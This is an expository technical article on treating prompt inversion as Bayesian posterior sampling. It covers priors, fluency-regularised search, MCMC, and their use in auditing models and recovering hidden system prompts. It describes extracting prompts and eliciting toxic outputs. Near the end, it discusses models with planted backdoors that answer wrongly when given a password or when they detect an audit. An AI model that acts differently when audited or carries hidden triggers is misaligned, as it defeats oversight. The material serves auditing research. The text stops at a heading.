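# Inferring prompts from outputs as Bayesian posterior sampling

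## What it means to infer a prompt from an output

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a *prompt*, it produces an *output*. Inferring a prompt means working backward from an output that the model has produced, or could produce, to the prompts that would lead to it. Many prompts can lead to the same output, including strings of symbols that nobody would type, so there is rarely a single answer.

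The Bayesian approach treats the unknown prompt as a random quantity. It starts with a probability distribution over prompts that reflects how plausible each one is apart from the output, then uses Bayes' rule to update that distribution on the output. Samples from the updated distribution, the *posterior*, are prompts that could plausibly have produced the output. The rival approach searches for the one prompt that makes the output most probable.

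### The probability of a reply

A model handles text as a sequence of *tokens*, each a word or a piece of one, from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary to come next. To generate text, software draws a token from those probabilities, appends it and repeats. The same computation can score a text that already exists: feed in the prompt followed by the text, look up the probability of each token that actually comes next, and multiply. For a prompt $x$ and a *target output* $y$ with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_m$, this gives

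$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}).$$

The *likelihood* of a prompt is the probability that the model produces the output when given that prompt. It is the product of the probabilities of the output's tokens, each conditioned on the prompt and the tokens before it. Suppose that after a certain prompt the model gives "over" a probability of 0.9, then "the" 0.98, "lazy" 0.95 and "dog" 0.99. The likelihood of that prompt for the output "over the lazy dog" is about 0.83. Likelihoods are far smaller for longer outputs, even when each word is fairly easy to guess. Fifty tokens with a probability of 0.5 each give a likelihood of about $10^{-15}$, so software adds the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities themselves.

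The product as written is the probability that the reply *begins* with $y$. To get the probability that the reply is exactly $y$, one also multiplies by the probability of the end-of-reply token. The product applies unchanged when the software samples at temperature 1, meaning that it uses the model's probabilities unaltered. If the software instead always takes the most probable token (greedy decoding), a prompt's likelihood is 1 if it produces $y$ and 0 otherwise.

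A chat model's prompt and output sit inside a template. The chat software puts a marker before the user's message to label it as the user's turn, another after it, and then one that opens the assistant's turn. Any standing instructions from the developer, the *system prompt*, usually come before all of this. Here $x$ is only the user's text and $y$ is only the text after the marker that opens the reply. The rest of the template stays fixed, so we can treat it as part of the model. The markers affect which outputs are likely. A model given "The quick brown fox jumps" as raw text would probably continue with "over the lazy dog", but given the same words as a user's message, it would answer them, perhaps with a remark about typing exercises.

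### Bayes' rule over prompts

The likelihood measures how strongly a prompt leads to $y$. It carries no information about whether anyone would write that prompt. This goes into the *prior*, $p_0(x)$, a probability distribution over prompts that one fixes before considering the output. Prior times likelihood is the probability that a random prompt from the prior is $x$ and that the model answers it with $y$. The same joint probability also equals the overall probability of $y$ times the probability of $x$ given $y$:

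$$p_0(x)\, p(y \mid x) = p(y)\, p(x \mid y).$$

Dividing by $p(y)$, and writing $Z$ for it, gives

$$p(x \mid y) = \frac{p_0(x)\, p(y \mid x)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{x'} p_0(x')\, p(y \mid x').$$

The *normalising constant* $Z$ is the probability of getting $y$ when the prompt comes from the prior.

Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, write down this posterior for questions and answers. They argue that the problem is ill-posed without a prior, and that neglecting the prior is why prompt optimisers so often return unreadable strings. They also write that they know of no earlier work that treats prompt learning itself as sampling, which understates what had already been done. Eighteen months earlier, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, had trained a model to write prompts for a given output, and had noted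 that the optimum of their training objective, at one setting, is exactly this posterior.

The formula is simple, but $Z$ is hard to compute because it sums over every possible prompt. A vocabulary of $|\mathcal{V}|$ tokens allows $|\mathcal{V}|^n$ prompts of length $n$. Modern vocabularies can exceed 100,000 tokens, and 100,000 tokens allow about $10^{50}$ prompts of only ten tokens. A computer that evaluated a billion of them per second would need $10^{41}$ seconds, and the universe is about $4 \times 10^{17}$ seconds old. *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) calls brute force impractical for anything longer than one token.

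One can estimate $Z$ by drawing prompts from the prior and averaging their likelihoods, and this average converges to $Z$ as the number of draws grows. But if only one prompt in a billion gives $y$ any appreciable probability, a million draws will almost certainly miss all such prompts, and the estimate will be far too low.

Comparing two prompts is much easier, because $Z$ cancels:

$$\frac{p(x_1 \mid y)}{p(x_2 \mid y)} = \frac{p_0(x_1)\, p(y \mid x_1)}{p_0(x_2)\, p(y \mid x_2)}.$$

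A few runs of the model are enough to compute the right-hand side. Many sampling methods are designed to need only ratios like this one.

### An example with four prompts

Suppose that only four prompts exist and that the target output is "The butler did it." All the numbers here are invented.

| Prompt | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Tell me something funny" | 0.6 | 0.001 | 0.0006 | 0.105 |
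| "How do murder mysteries end?" | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.527 |
| "Who is the killer in old whodunits?" | 0.0999 | 0.02 | 0.001998 | 0.351 |
| A string of gibberish | 0.0001 | 0.9 | 0.00009 | 0.016 |

The products add up to $Z = 0.005688$, and dividing each product by $Z$ gives the last column.

Of a million imagined users, 600,000 ask for something funny, and 600 of them get the line "The butler did it." Another 300,000 ask how murder mysteries end, and 3,000 get it. The question about the killer comes from 99,900 users, of whom 1,998 get it. The remaining 100 paste in the gibberish, and 90 get it. In total, 5,688 users get the line, and 3,000 of them, or 53%, asked how murder mysteries end. Only 90, or about 2%, pasted in the gibberish, although it produces the line nine times in ten.

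The *maximum-likelihood prompt* is the gibberish, whose likelihood is 45 times the next highest. The *MAP prompt* (for "maximum a posteriori"), the one with the highest posterior probability, is the question about how murder mysteries end. A sampler returns that question in about half of draws, the question about the killer in about a third, the request for something funny in about a tenth, and the gibberish in about one in 63.

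In the example with four prompts, the MAP prompt has more than half of the posterior probability. A real prompt has many nearly equivalent wordings, each with a tiny share of the probability, so the single most probable string may not represent the rest of the posterior well.

In real models, it is easy to find implausible prompts that make an output more likely than plausible prompts do. In *Was it Slander?*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2024) computed the probability that GPT-2, a small early language model, would output "Your face is ugly" after various prompts. After a direct request for an insult, the probability rounded to zero. After "Your face is pretty.", it was about 6 in a million. After a jumble of English fragments and Japanese characters found by their search program, it was 0.391, roughly 69,000 times higher. The ordinary sentence therefore has the higher posterior probability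 if the prior favours it over the jumble by more than that factor. Any reasonable model of English will favour it by far more.

### Tempering

Sometimes one wants the likelihood to count for more, or for less. *Tempering* raises it to a power $\lambda$:

$$p_\lambda(x \mid y) \propto p_0(x)\, p(y \mid x)^{\lambda}.$$

At $\lambda = 1$ this is the ordinary posterior, and at $\lambda = 0$ it is just the prior. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, all the probability moves to the maximum-likelihood prompt, provided its prior is above zero. In the butler example, $\lambda = 1/2$ gives the request for something funny 30% and the gibberish about 0.2%. At $\lambda = 2$ the gibberish rises to 53% and the request for something funny falls to 0.4%.

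With $\lambda = 2$, the tempered distribution is the correct posterior if someone sent the same prompt twice and got "The butler did it" both times, because the likelihood of the pair is the square of the original likelihood. Suspecting the gibberish then becomes reasonable. If the line has appeared only once, the same distribution overstates the evidence, but it may still be useful to someone who will accept stranger prompts if they work more reliably.

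Tempering often enters through a training setting. A common way to train a prompt-writing model $q$ is to reward it for the log-likelihood of its prompts and to penalise it, with a weight $\beta$, for its distance from the prior:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}[\log p(y \mid x)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_0).$$

Algebra turns the expression into $-\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_{1/\beta})$ plus a constant, where $p_{1/\beta}$ is the tempered posterior with $\lambda = 1/\beta$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when the two are the same, so the best possible $q$ is that tempered posterior. Li and colleagues state the case $\beta = 1$, which gives the plain posterior. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.5 to get stronger results sets $\lambda = 2$, which squares the likelihood.

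### Recovering a prompt and eliciting an output

Researchers use the word *inversion* for two different tasks. In the *recovery* task, someone actually sent a prompt, and the goal is to get that text back. Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) set up this problem for hidden prompts in *Language Model Inversion*. They trained a second model to reconstruct a hidden prompt from the probabilities that Llama-2 7B, an open model from Meta, assigned to every possible next token after it. This second model recovered 27% of the prompts exactly. An inverter trained instead on text sampled from the chat version recovered none exactly, though it often got many of the words right.

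Later work has improved recovery, mostly by using more information from inside the model. Nazir, Finlayson and Morris (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, use the probabilities from several successive steps. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) gives a method that is guaranteed to recover the prompt exactly, but it requires the model's hidden states, the internal numbers from which the model computes its predictions. Skapars and colleagues (2025) compared recovery from text alone with recovery from probabilities. For random inputs of under four tokens to a very small model, their search recovered 94% exactly when it had the full probabilities at each of 100 output positions, and 17% when it had just the 100 output tokens.

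Bayes' rule limits how often a prompt can be recovered from text. If prompts come from the prior, no method given only $y$ can guess correctly more often than the posterior probability of the MAP prompt, which is 53% for the butler line. Several outputs from the same hidden prompt raise this limit, because their likelihoods multiply and wrong candidates quickly lose probability. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) distinguishes attackers seeking a user's prompt, who have a single output, from attackers seeking a system prompt, who can keep sending queries and collect many outputs.

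The *elicitation* task is to find a prompt that would lead the model to produce $y$. There is no hidden prompt to recover, and the model may never have produced $y$ before. Auditors, who examine models for unwanted behaviour, usually face this task. *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (2023) frames auditing as a search for pairs of prompts and outputs that meet a criterion, such as a harmless prompt with a toxic output.

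A method can succeed at elicitation and still fail completely at recovery. In *Was it Slander?*, Skapars and colleagues imagine a user who accuses a developer's chatbot of making an offensive remark but will not reveal the prompt. They use *exact inversion* to mean finding the user's prompt, and *weak inversion* to mean finding any prompt that makes the remark at least as probable as the user's prompt does. On 30 short conversations, a search that started from copies of the output achieved weak inversion 99% of the time and never achieved exact inversion. Most of the prompts it found were the target text surrounded by odd material, which seemed to make the model repeat the text.

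Most prompts of that kind are of little use to an auditor. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) argues that fixed sets of test questions are too small to catch rare failures, while optimised prompts tend to be peculiar strings that real users are unlikely to send. An auditor wants to find ordinary messages that occasionally get very bad responses. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) catalogues more than 1,300 patterns of odd or harmful behaviour in six models that anyone can download, each in response to a single message. One user, tired from scrubbing a kitchen floor, asked for the best grout cleaner, and the reply included a sexual advance. Another posed an ethical dilemma in English and got an answer in Russian. Such failures may be too rare to turn up in testing but still reach users, because a deployed model receives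 far more calls, on more varied inputs, than its testers can make (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026, *PosteriorBench*).

Auditors also want more than one prompt. Li and colleagues give the example of "over the lazy dog", which a model will produce after "The quick brown fox jumps" and also after an instruction to repeat the phrase. Maximising the likelihood alone would reveal only one of these prompts. The posterior includes both, in proportion to how often each would occur. It also penalises prompts that copy the output. A prompt that contains the whole of $y$ has a likelihood near 1, but its prior includes the probability of every copied token, so for a long and unusual output most of the improbability moves from the likelihood into the prior.

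The same reasoning extends from one fixed text to a class of outputs. Xun and colleagues define a posterior over all transcripts that show some behaviour $S$, and the probability of the behaviour, $p(S)$, replaces $Z$. If the transcripts include messages from a program that simulates users, samples from this posterior show which messages trigger the behaviour.

### Choosing the prior

In the posterior, a prompt's plausibility comes only from $p_0$, so an auditor has to choose $p_0$ carefully. The easiest choice is a *base model*, which has been trained to predict text in general but not yet to act as an assistant. It can score any string with the same product of token probabilities as before, multiplied by the probability that the prompt ends where it does. Without that last factor, the probabilities of all prompts, across all lengths, would not add up to one. Each extra token multiplies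 the prior by a number below 1, so this prior tends to give shorter prompts higher probability.

A base model, however, also assigns probability to web pages, novels and computer code, none of which closely resemble chat messages. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained models on the users' side of real conversations with ChatGPT. They compared these models with others by *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts each token on average, with 1 as the perfect score. On held-out messages from the same collection, a base model with 8 billion parameters scored 98.29, the assistant version of that model, instructed to play a user, scored 26.19, and their own model, UserLM-8b, scored 5.60. UserLM had the advantage of training on that collection, but the gap was still wide on a separate set of conversations, where the base model scored 89.98, the assistant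 40.25 and UserLM 14.92. Over a message of twenty tokens, the difference between 89.98 and 14.92 compounds to a factor of about $4 \times 10^{15}$. This factor does not cancel in $Z$, because it does not apply equally to every prompt. The base model assigns the probability missing from real messages to other kinds of text, and some of that text then appears among the samples.

A prior can also cover just one kind of prompt. UserLM takes a short description of what the user wants and writes messages to match. Rahn and colleagues train a generator on public collections of user queries. Given a category, such as queries in Chinese about family roles, the generator writes many different messages that fit it.

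A fixed template is narrower still. It might be "Write a ___ poem about ___", with a list of allowed words for each blank and zero prior probability for every other prompt. A hundred adjectives and a thousand topics make 100,000 prompts, few enough to evaluate one by one. $Z$ can then be summed directly, without a sampler, but the posterior excludes every prompt outside the template.

The prior also determines what $Z$ means. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, from the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), defines the probability of an unwanted output only with respect to a stated distribution of inputs. Similarly, $Z$ approximates the rate at which users would see $y$ only to the extent that the prior resembles the prompts they write.

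In *PTP*, Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) avoid human text for most of the training of an inverse model, which runs backwards from a response to its prompt and can draw several different prompts from one response. In the main stage, they train it only on text that the target model has generated, starting a sequence from each token in the vocabulary. They argue that an inverse model trained on natural text would guess prompts from patterns in the dataset instead of from the target's behaviour. They then fine-tune the model on a small set of real prompts to bring it closer to natural language. Their concern is fair if the aim is to study the target model alone, but excluding natural text does not remove the prior. An inverse model learns a prior from whichever prompts are in its training data, and starting once from every token in the vocabulary creates a prior in which a message is as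 likely to open with a rare symbol as with "The".

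## The case for searching for the single best prompt

A search for the prompt with the highest likelihood needs no prior, while anyone who samples from a posterior has to defend one. Anyone who doubts the search result can give the prompt to the target model and look at the output, without having to trust the search program or agree with the auditor about how people write prompts.

### What one working prompt proves

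Suppose a developer promises that a model will never output a certain customer's address. A single prompt that produces the address breaks the promise, even if the prompt is strange and unlikely to be sent.

Under greedy decoding, a prompt with a likelihood above 0.5 must produce $y$, as Jones, Dragan and colleagues point out in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*. The likelihood is the product of the token probabilities, so each of these must also exceed 0.5, which makes each token the most probable one at its step. Much lower likelihoods can be enough. For example, if each of three tokens has a probability of 0.3 and every alternative has less, the likelihood is only 0.027, but greedy decoding still produces those three tokens.

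Jones and colleagues give this inflation of small probabilities as a reason to maximise instead of sampling. It is a good reason to distrust a posterior computed at temperature 1 when the deployed model decodes greedily. But a sampler can also use the greedy likelihood, and the posterior is then the prior restricted to prompts that produce the observed output under greedy decoding.

Security is a harder case for the sampler. Attackers choose prompts because they work, so it hardly matters how often ordinary users would send them. The relevant number is the highest likelihood of any prompt, $M = \max_x p(y \mid x)$, and it is never smaller than $Z$:

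$$Z = \sum_x p_0(x)\, p(y \mid x) \;\le\; M \sum_x p_0(x) = M.$$

This holds for every prior. In the butler example, $M$ is 0.9 and $Z$ is about 0.006. A proof that $M$ is below one in a billion would cap the output's rate at that level for any population of users.

A search does not supply that proof. The best prompt it finds shows only that $M$ is at least as high as the value that prompt achieves, and Jones and colleagues leave open the problem of certifying that a failure does not exist. As Skapars and colleagues note, a search may fail because no such prompt exists, because the prompt has a different length, or because the search missed it. They suggest interpreting a failed search by the method's success rate. Their search found 90% of random four-token inputs within 1,000 steps, so after a failed search they would conclude with 90% confidence that no four-token input produces the output.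 But an auditor can do without a prior only when the search succeeds, so this conclusion requires one. If the chance that such an input exists was 50% before the search, a failed search lowers it to about 9%. If it was 90%, a failed search lowers it only to about 47%.

### The objective, with and without a fluency term

The plain search maximises $\log p(y \mid x)$. Many programs add a *fluency term*, which rewards prompts that a language model finds probable:

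$$\hat{x}_\beta = \arg\max_x \big[\log p(y \mid x) + \beta \log p_0(x)\big].$$

With $\beta = 0$, the maximizer is the maximum-likelihood prompt. With $\beta = 1$, the bracketed expression equals $\log p(x \mid y) + \log Z$. Since $Z$ is the same for every prompt, the maximizer is the MAP prompt, and the program does not need to compute $Z$. For any other positive weight, dividing the bracketed expression by $\beta$ leaves the maximizer unchanged and gives $\tfrac{1}{\beta}\log p(y \mid x) + \log p_0(x)$, which is the logarithm of the tempered posterior with $\lambda = 1/\beta$, up to a constant. For example, a fluency weight of 5 is equivalent to taking the fifth root of the likelihood.

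The weight $\beta$ also appeared in the training objective for a prompt-writing model $q$. That objective is the average of this bracket over prompts drawn from $q$, plus $\beta$ times the entropy of $q$, which measures how widely $q$ spreads its probability. Without the entropy term, the best $q$ would put all its probability on $\hat{x}_\beta$.

In the butler example, each of the four prompts scores highest for some range of the weight $\beta$. The gibberish scores highest below about 0.55, and the question about the killer scores highest from there to 0.63. The question about how murder mysteries end scores highest from 0.63 to 3.32, and the request for something funny does so above that. A moderate change in $\beta$ can replace nonsense with an ordinary question.

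Published weights are hard to compare because many programs use the prompt's average log-probability per token instead of the total. For a prompt of ten tokens, a weight of 1 on the average is a weight of 0.1 on the total, which is equivalent to raising the likelihood to the tenth power, so a search that looks strongly regularised may be close to plain maximum likelihood.

### Searching by substitution

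Prompts consist of discrete tokens, so a program cannot improve them through tiny adjustments. Most searches instead use the gradient, which measures how the objective responds to tiny changes in the numbers that represent each token inside the model. The program uses the gradient to estimate the effect of substituting any other token, tries some of the most promising substitutions, keeps the best, and repeats. The estimates are rough because swapping a token is not a tiny change. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) found that helpful substitutions were nearly as common low in the program's shortlist as high in it, although those near the top tended to bring larger gains.

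### Two studies from 2023

Early work on such searches aimed to replace handwritten prompts with better ones. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) calls that goal somewhat obsolete, now that models respond well to plain language. Two studies from 2023 used search to examine the models themselves.

Jones and colleagues audited GPT-2 (762 million parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). Their targets included comments of one to three tokens that at least half of human raters had called toxic. They searched for prompts of two to eight tokens that the model would complete with exactly that comment under greedy decoding. To rule out copying, they did not allow the prompt to share tokens with the comment. On three-token comments, the search failed more often than it succeeded. Some comments may have had no working prompt, so they also calculated the success rate over only the comments that at least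 one run of any method had elicited. By that measure, their search succeeded 58% of the time for three-token comments on GPT-2, compared with 29% and 4% for two earlier methods.

They also searched for prompts that lead to the names of the 100 US senators then in office. The average success rate was 72% on GPT-2 and 58% on GPT-J, falling to 55% and 41% with only lowercase tokens. Some of these prompts were readable and informative. GPT-2 completed "Oklahoma Senator" with John Cornyn, a senator for Texas, and "Florida governor" with Rick Scott, who no longer held that office. But many prompts in the study were gibberish, so to find examples to show readers, they added a fluency term with a weight of 0, 0.5 or 1, and sometimes set the prompt's opening words in advance.

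Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, searched for prompts that reproduce the whole range of another prompt's outputs. For each of 100 instructions, they drew 100 outputs from Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, and searched for the prompt that gave those outputs the highest total log-likelihood. With enough outputs, this is the same as minimising the KL divergence between the original prompt's outputs and the new prompt's. For comparison, they asked GPT-4 to guess the prompt from the outputs. For "Describe the star formation process.", GPT-4 suggested "What leads to the creation of new stars?", with a divergence of 16.3. The search returned a jumble of word fragments in two alphabets, with a divergence of 4.4.

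When the search started from GPT-4's guess, it improved on the guess for 92% of the instructions. The garbled prompts often worked on other models too. On Google's Gemini Pro, 75 of 100 got a reply that GPT-4 judged to be a faithful answer to the original instruction. The odd tokens also affected the outputs, since replacing one with a placeholder generally changed them more than replacing a token of the original instruction did.

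Adding a fluency penalty made the prompts less strange but also less accurate. The search with the penalty came closer to the original than the search without it on only 30% of the instructions. Melamed and colleagues gave the penalty a weight of 0.05. Because they averaged the log-likelihood over 100 outputs, the weight in the MAP objective would be 0.01. Their penalty was therefore five times as heavy as it would be under Bayes' rule ($\beta = 5$).

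### Whether a fluency term makes prompts readable

The usual objection to optimising prompts is that it produces unreadable strings, and that a model's response to them reveals little about ordinary use. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) give some evidence for this in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*. They found that optimised prompts consist mainly of punctuation and nouns that are rare in the training data, and that a small subset of the model's internal activations is enough to distinguish them from natural prompts. An auditor who uses such a string to explain a failure may be explaining only how the model handles strange text.

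Defenders of optimisation can reply that this objection applies only when $\beta = 0$, and that with a fluency term an ordinary prompt should score highest. They are right about the objective. With a single target output, a jumble may have the highest likelihood, as seems to be the case for the GPT-2 insult, but a large enough fluency penalty gives it a lower score than an ordinary prompt.

But some searches return unreadable prompts because they fail to find the best one. In the experiment by Melamed and colleagues, no prompt can beat the original on average, because a KL divergence is never below zero, and the original did beat the prompts from every method on at least 99% of the instructions. The original is also ordinary English, so it is better than the unreadable prompts on both likelihood and fluency, yet the search didn't find it. Adding a fluency term changes which prompt is best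 but doesn't necessarily make that prompt easier to find.

Nando Tezoh and colleagues tested the MAP objective with $\beta = 1$ on 371 trivia questions, using a model with a billion parameters. From a random start, gradient-guided substitution found prompts that made the answer about as probable as the human-written question did, but were far less fluent. For the answer "Roger Federer", it returned a string of fragments containing part of the name. The human-written questions had a similar likelihood and a much higher prior, so the prompts it found scored far below the MAP prompt.

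They then started the search from a question written by a second model, trained to work backwards from answers. With the penalty, the search now produced questions that largely overlapped with the human ones in fluency, though likelihood fell somewhat. Without the penalty, the questions were still far less fluent, so the penalty contributed to the fluency. Similarly, Li and colleagues report that building their prompt-writer from a pretrained language model made its text more fluent than their training objective required.

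### Fluent optimisation since 2024

An auditor may not know which fluency weight will give useful prompts. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) avoids choosing one. Its program, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), keeps a population of eight prompts, scores each with a different weight, and returns the range of trade-offs. One test looked for prompts that would make Pythia-12B, an open model, continue with "dog". The prompt "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your" made "dog" the most probable next token, with a perplexity of 91, compared with around 40 for ordinary passages of that length. The prompt that favoured "dog" most strongly was a jumble of fragments and punctuation with a perplexity of 18,840. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025) found the same trade-off with a different search method, where a heavier perplexity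 term gave more fluent prompts but lower accuracy on the task. EPO is still used for interpretability. *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent* (2026), for instance, uses it to steer a model away from a given persona.

More recent work has mostly changed how the search generates new candidates. Improving a sentence may require replacing several words at once, and a program that changes one token at a time has to pass through broken sentences to do so. In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) therefore combined EPO with models that rewrite text. One variant periodically has GPT-4o rewrite the current prompts. The other keeps the tokens that contribute most to the target and has a second language model fill in the rest. They tested both variants by searching for text that strongly activates each of 205 internal features, which are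 directions in a model's activations that ideally each correspond to one concept. Among prompts of acceptable fluency, the fill-in variant achieved higher activation than plain EPO on 60% of the features and lower activation on 37%.

Their measure of fluency, the average log-probability per token, had a correlation of 0.94 with human ratings on a sample of prompts. But a search can still find text that scores well without being fluent. The most probable text is often one word repeated, so they excluded prompts that were too predictable as well as those that were too strange. Jones and colleagues had already run into the same problem with neural toxicity classifiers, when their search found text that fooled the classifier without showing the behaviour they wanted.

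Cardoso and colleagues question whether the fluency penalty is useful when the goal is to understand a feature. On 50 features, most of them difficult, heavier penalties led to weaker activations. Three raters, one of them an author, then judged how clearly prompts for 60 features showed what the feature responds to. A penalty made no significant difference to the ratings. Prompts from their own program, which builds several separate groups of prompts from tokens to which the model assigns high probability and then improves them by substitution, were rated significantly clearer. Readers could often recognise the concept in a prompt that was not a sentence, so fluency and interpretability are partly separate aims.

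Better search has improved the recovery of hidden prompts much more than the fluency term has. Skapars and colleagues gave several methods the full probabilities for one output token of a very small model. Their own search recovered 79.5% of random inputs of up to ten tokens exactly, against 11.8% for greedy coordinate gradient, a standard substitution search, and 10.1% for the method of Jones and colleagues. Adding a fluency term raised recovery from 95.7% to 98.1% on children's stories like those in the model's training data, and from 87.6% to 88.7% on Reddit comments, but lowered it from 79.5% to 75.3% on random strings. A prior should have these effects because it steers the search toward prompts that resemble fluent text, which random strings do not. The effects are small here because the full probabilities already carry so much information about the prompt.

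Models with planted triggers directly test the worst-case argument, because the experimenters know that a working prompt exists. Graham and colleagues trained small models to answer science questions wrongly whenever a secret password appeared, and then searched for the password. EPO recovered a one-token password in 5.1% of attempts, compared with 2.5% for the search without a fluency term. Neither method recovered a password of two or three tokens. Graham and colleagues attribute this to the lack of any signal until the whole password is in place, which means a token-by-token search has nothing to guide it.

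Another of their models answered wrongly when a system log suggested that it was being audited. EPO failed to find text resembling that trigger when it maximised the probability of wrong answers. When it instead maximised an internal signal of the trigger, its prompts produced the wrong answers nearly every time. But the researchers had needed examples of the trigger to find that signal.

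## Sampling by repeated edits: Markov chain Monte Carlo and Langevin dynamics

A substitution search repeatedly edits a prompt and keeps the edits that raise its score. The same loop can become a sampler if it also accepts some edits that lower the score. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) sets how often to accept them so that, over a long run, each prompt appears in proportion to its posterior probability. The run is a *Markov chain*, a random sequence in which each prompt depends only on the one before it.

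People who favour these methods point out that an auditor only needs to be able to compute prior times likelihood for one prompt at a time. The auditor doesn't have to estimate $Z$ or train a sampler, so they can switch to another target output or prior and start again at once. The chain also converges to the exact posterior in the limit, even if a poor source of edits slows it down. The main drawback is the length of the run, and much of the research on text tries to find edits that make it short enough to be practical.

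### The acceptance rule

The score of a prompt $x$ is $\pi(x) = p_0(x)\,p(y \mid x)$, its posterior before division by $Z$. Given the current prompt $x$, the program draws a candidate $x'$ from a *proposal distribution* $q(x' \mid x)$, for example by replacing a random token. It moves to $x'$ with an acceptance probability $\alpha(x' \mid x)$. Otherwise it stays at $x$ and counts $x$ again.

If a large number of chains already follow the posterior, they should still follow it after one more step. One way to guarantee this is *detailed balance*, which means that moves from $x$ to $x'$ are exactly as common as moves back:

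$$\frac{\pi(x)}{Z}\, q(x' \mid x)\, \alpha(x' \mid x) = \frac{\pi(x')}{Z}\, q(x \mid x')\, \alpha(x \mid x').$$

$Z$ appears on both sides and cancels. Rearranging gives

$$\frac{\alpha(x' \mid x)}{\alpha(x \mid x')} = r, \qquad r = \frac{\pi(x')\, q(x \mid x')}{\pi(x)\, q(x' \mid x)}.$$

Detailed balance fixes only the ratio of the two acceptance probabilities. To waste as few proposals as possible, one sets the larger of them to 1, which gives

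$$\alpha(x' \mid x) = \min(1, r).$$

This is the Metropolis–Hastings rule. Nicholas Metropolis and colleagues published it for symmetric proposals in 1953, and W. K. Hastings extended it to other proposals in 1970. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) applies the rule to texts that a model rarely produces.

With symmetric proposals, $q(x \mid x')$ equals $q(x' \mid x)$, so $r$ is the ratio of the two scores. In the butler example, the program accepts a move from "How do murder mysteries end?" to "Tell me something funny" with probability 0.0006/0.003 = 0.2, and a move from the same question to the gibberish with probability 0.00009/0.003 = 0.03. It always accepts the reverse moves.

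If 5,688 chains are spread over the four prompts in proportion to their posterior probabilities, 3,000 are at the question about how murder mysteries end and 600 are at the request for something funny. Each chain proposes one of the other three prompts at random. About 1,000 of the 3,000 propose the request for something funny, and about 200 of those move there. About 200 of the 600 propose the question about murder mysteries, and all of those move. Moves between every other pair of prompts also balance on average, so the expected number of chains at each prompt stays the same.

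Balance ensures that a chain already distributed according to the posterior stays that way, but the chain must also converge to the posterior from any starting prompt. This requires that the proposals can eventually lead from any prompt to any other, and that the chain does not return to the same prompts at fixed intervals. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) calls these conditions quite minimal, and most kinds of random editing meet them.

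The factor $q(x \mid x')/q(x' \mid x)$ is easy to leave out when a language model writes the proposals. Suppose there are only two prompts, and the model turns the first into the second ten times as often as the reverse. Without the factor, the chain will overstate the odds of the second prompt tenfold. *Verbalized Particle Posterior* (2026) has a language model revise written hypotheses in light of their errors, then accepts each revision based on the likelihood ratio alone. That rule would be exact if the revisions were fresh draws from the prior. Revisions meant to correct errors are not, so the long-run distribution leans toward whatever the model tends to write.

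### Editing one token at a time

*Gibbs sampling* redraws a single token from the posterior while holding the rest of the prompt fixed. Such a draw satisfies detailed balance by itself, so the acceptance probability is always 1. But each update requires scoring the prompt with every token in the vocabulary at that position, which takes 100,000 evaluations for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Many updates also change nothing, as Grathwohl, Swersky and colleagues (2021) point out in *Oops I Took A Gradient*. In their example, an image of a handwritten digit, a background pixel will almost certainly keep its value. A word in a sentence is often unlikely to change too, because few other words fit around its neighbours.

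It takes less computation to draw the new token from a language model and use the acceptance rule to correct for the model's bias toward certain tokens. *Exposing the Implicit Energy Networks behind Masked Language Models via Metropolis--Hastings* (2021) does this with masked language models such as BERT, which predict a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. These models do not directly give a probability for a whole text, but their predictions work well as proposals. *Mix and Match* (2022) uses the same proposals to generate text with chosen attributes.

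Nando Tezoh and colleagues sample questions for a given answer in this way. Their program replaces one or two tokens in 60% of steps, inserts tokens in 20% and deletes tokens in 20%. The new tokens can come from an ordinary model, which predicts each token from the text to its left, or from a reverse model, which predicts it from the answer and the text to its right.

The acceptance rule for an insertion is simpler than one might expect. To lengthen a prompt of $n$ tokens, the program picks one of $n+1$ gaps and draws a token $t$ with probability $P(t)$. To undo this, it would pick that token out of the $n+1$ in the longer prompt and delete it. The factors of $1/(n+1)$ cancel, as do the equal rates of insertion and deletion, leaving

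$$r = \frac{\pi(x')}{\pi(x)\, P(t)}.$$

If the model that proposes $t$ is also the prior, then appending $t$ to the end of the prompt multiplies the prior by exactly $P(t)$. That factor cancels too, so the decision depends only on how $t$ changes the likelihood. This is why the prior needs to include the probability that the prompt ends where it does. The prior that Nando Tezoh and colleagues print lacks this factor, so nothing in it discourages a question from growing at the end.

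They start each chain from a question written by the reverse model and keep only the last question. If the chain is too short, much of the last question's wording may still come from the first.

### Rewriting several tokens at once

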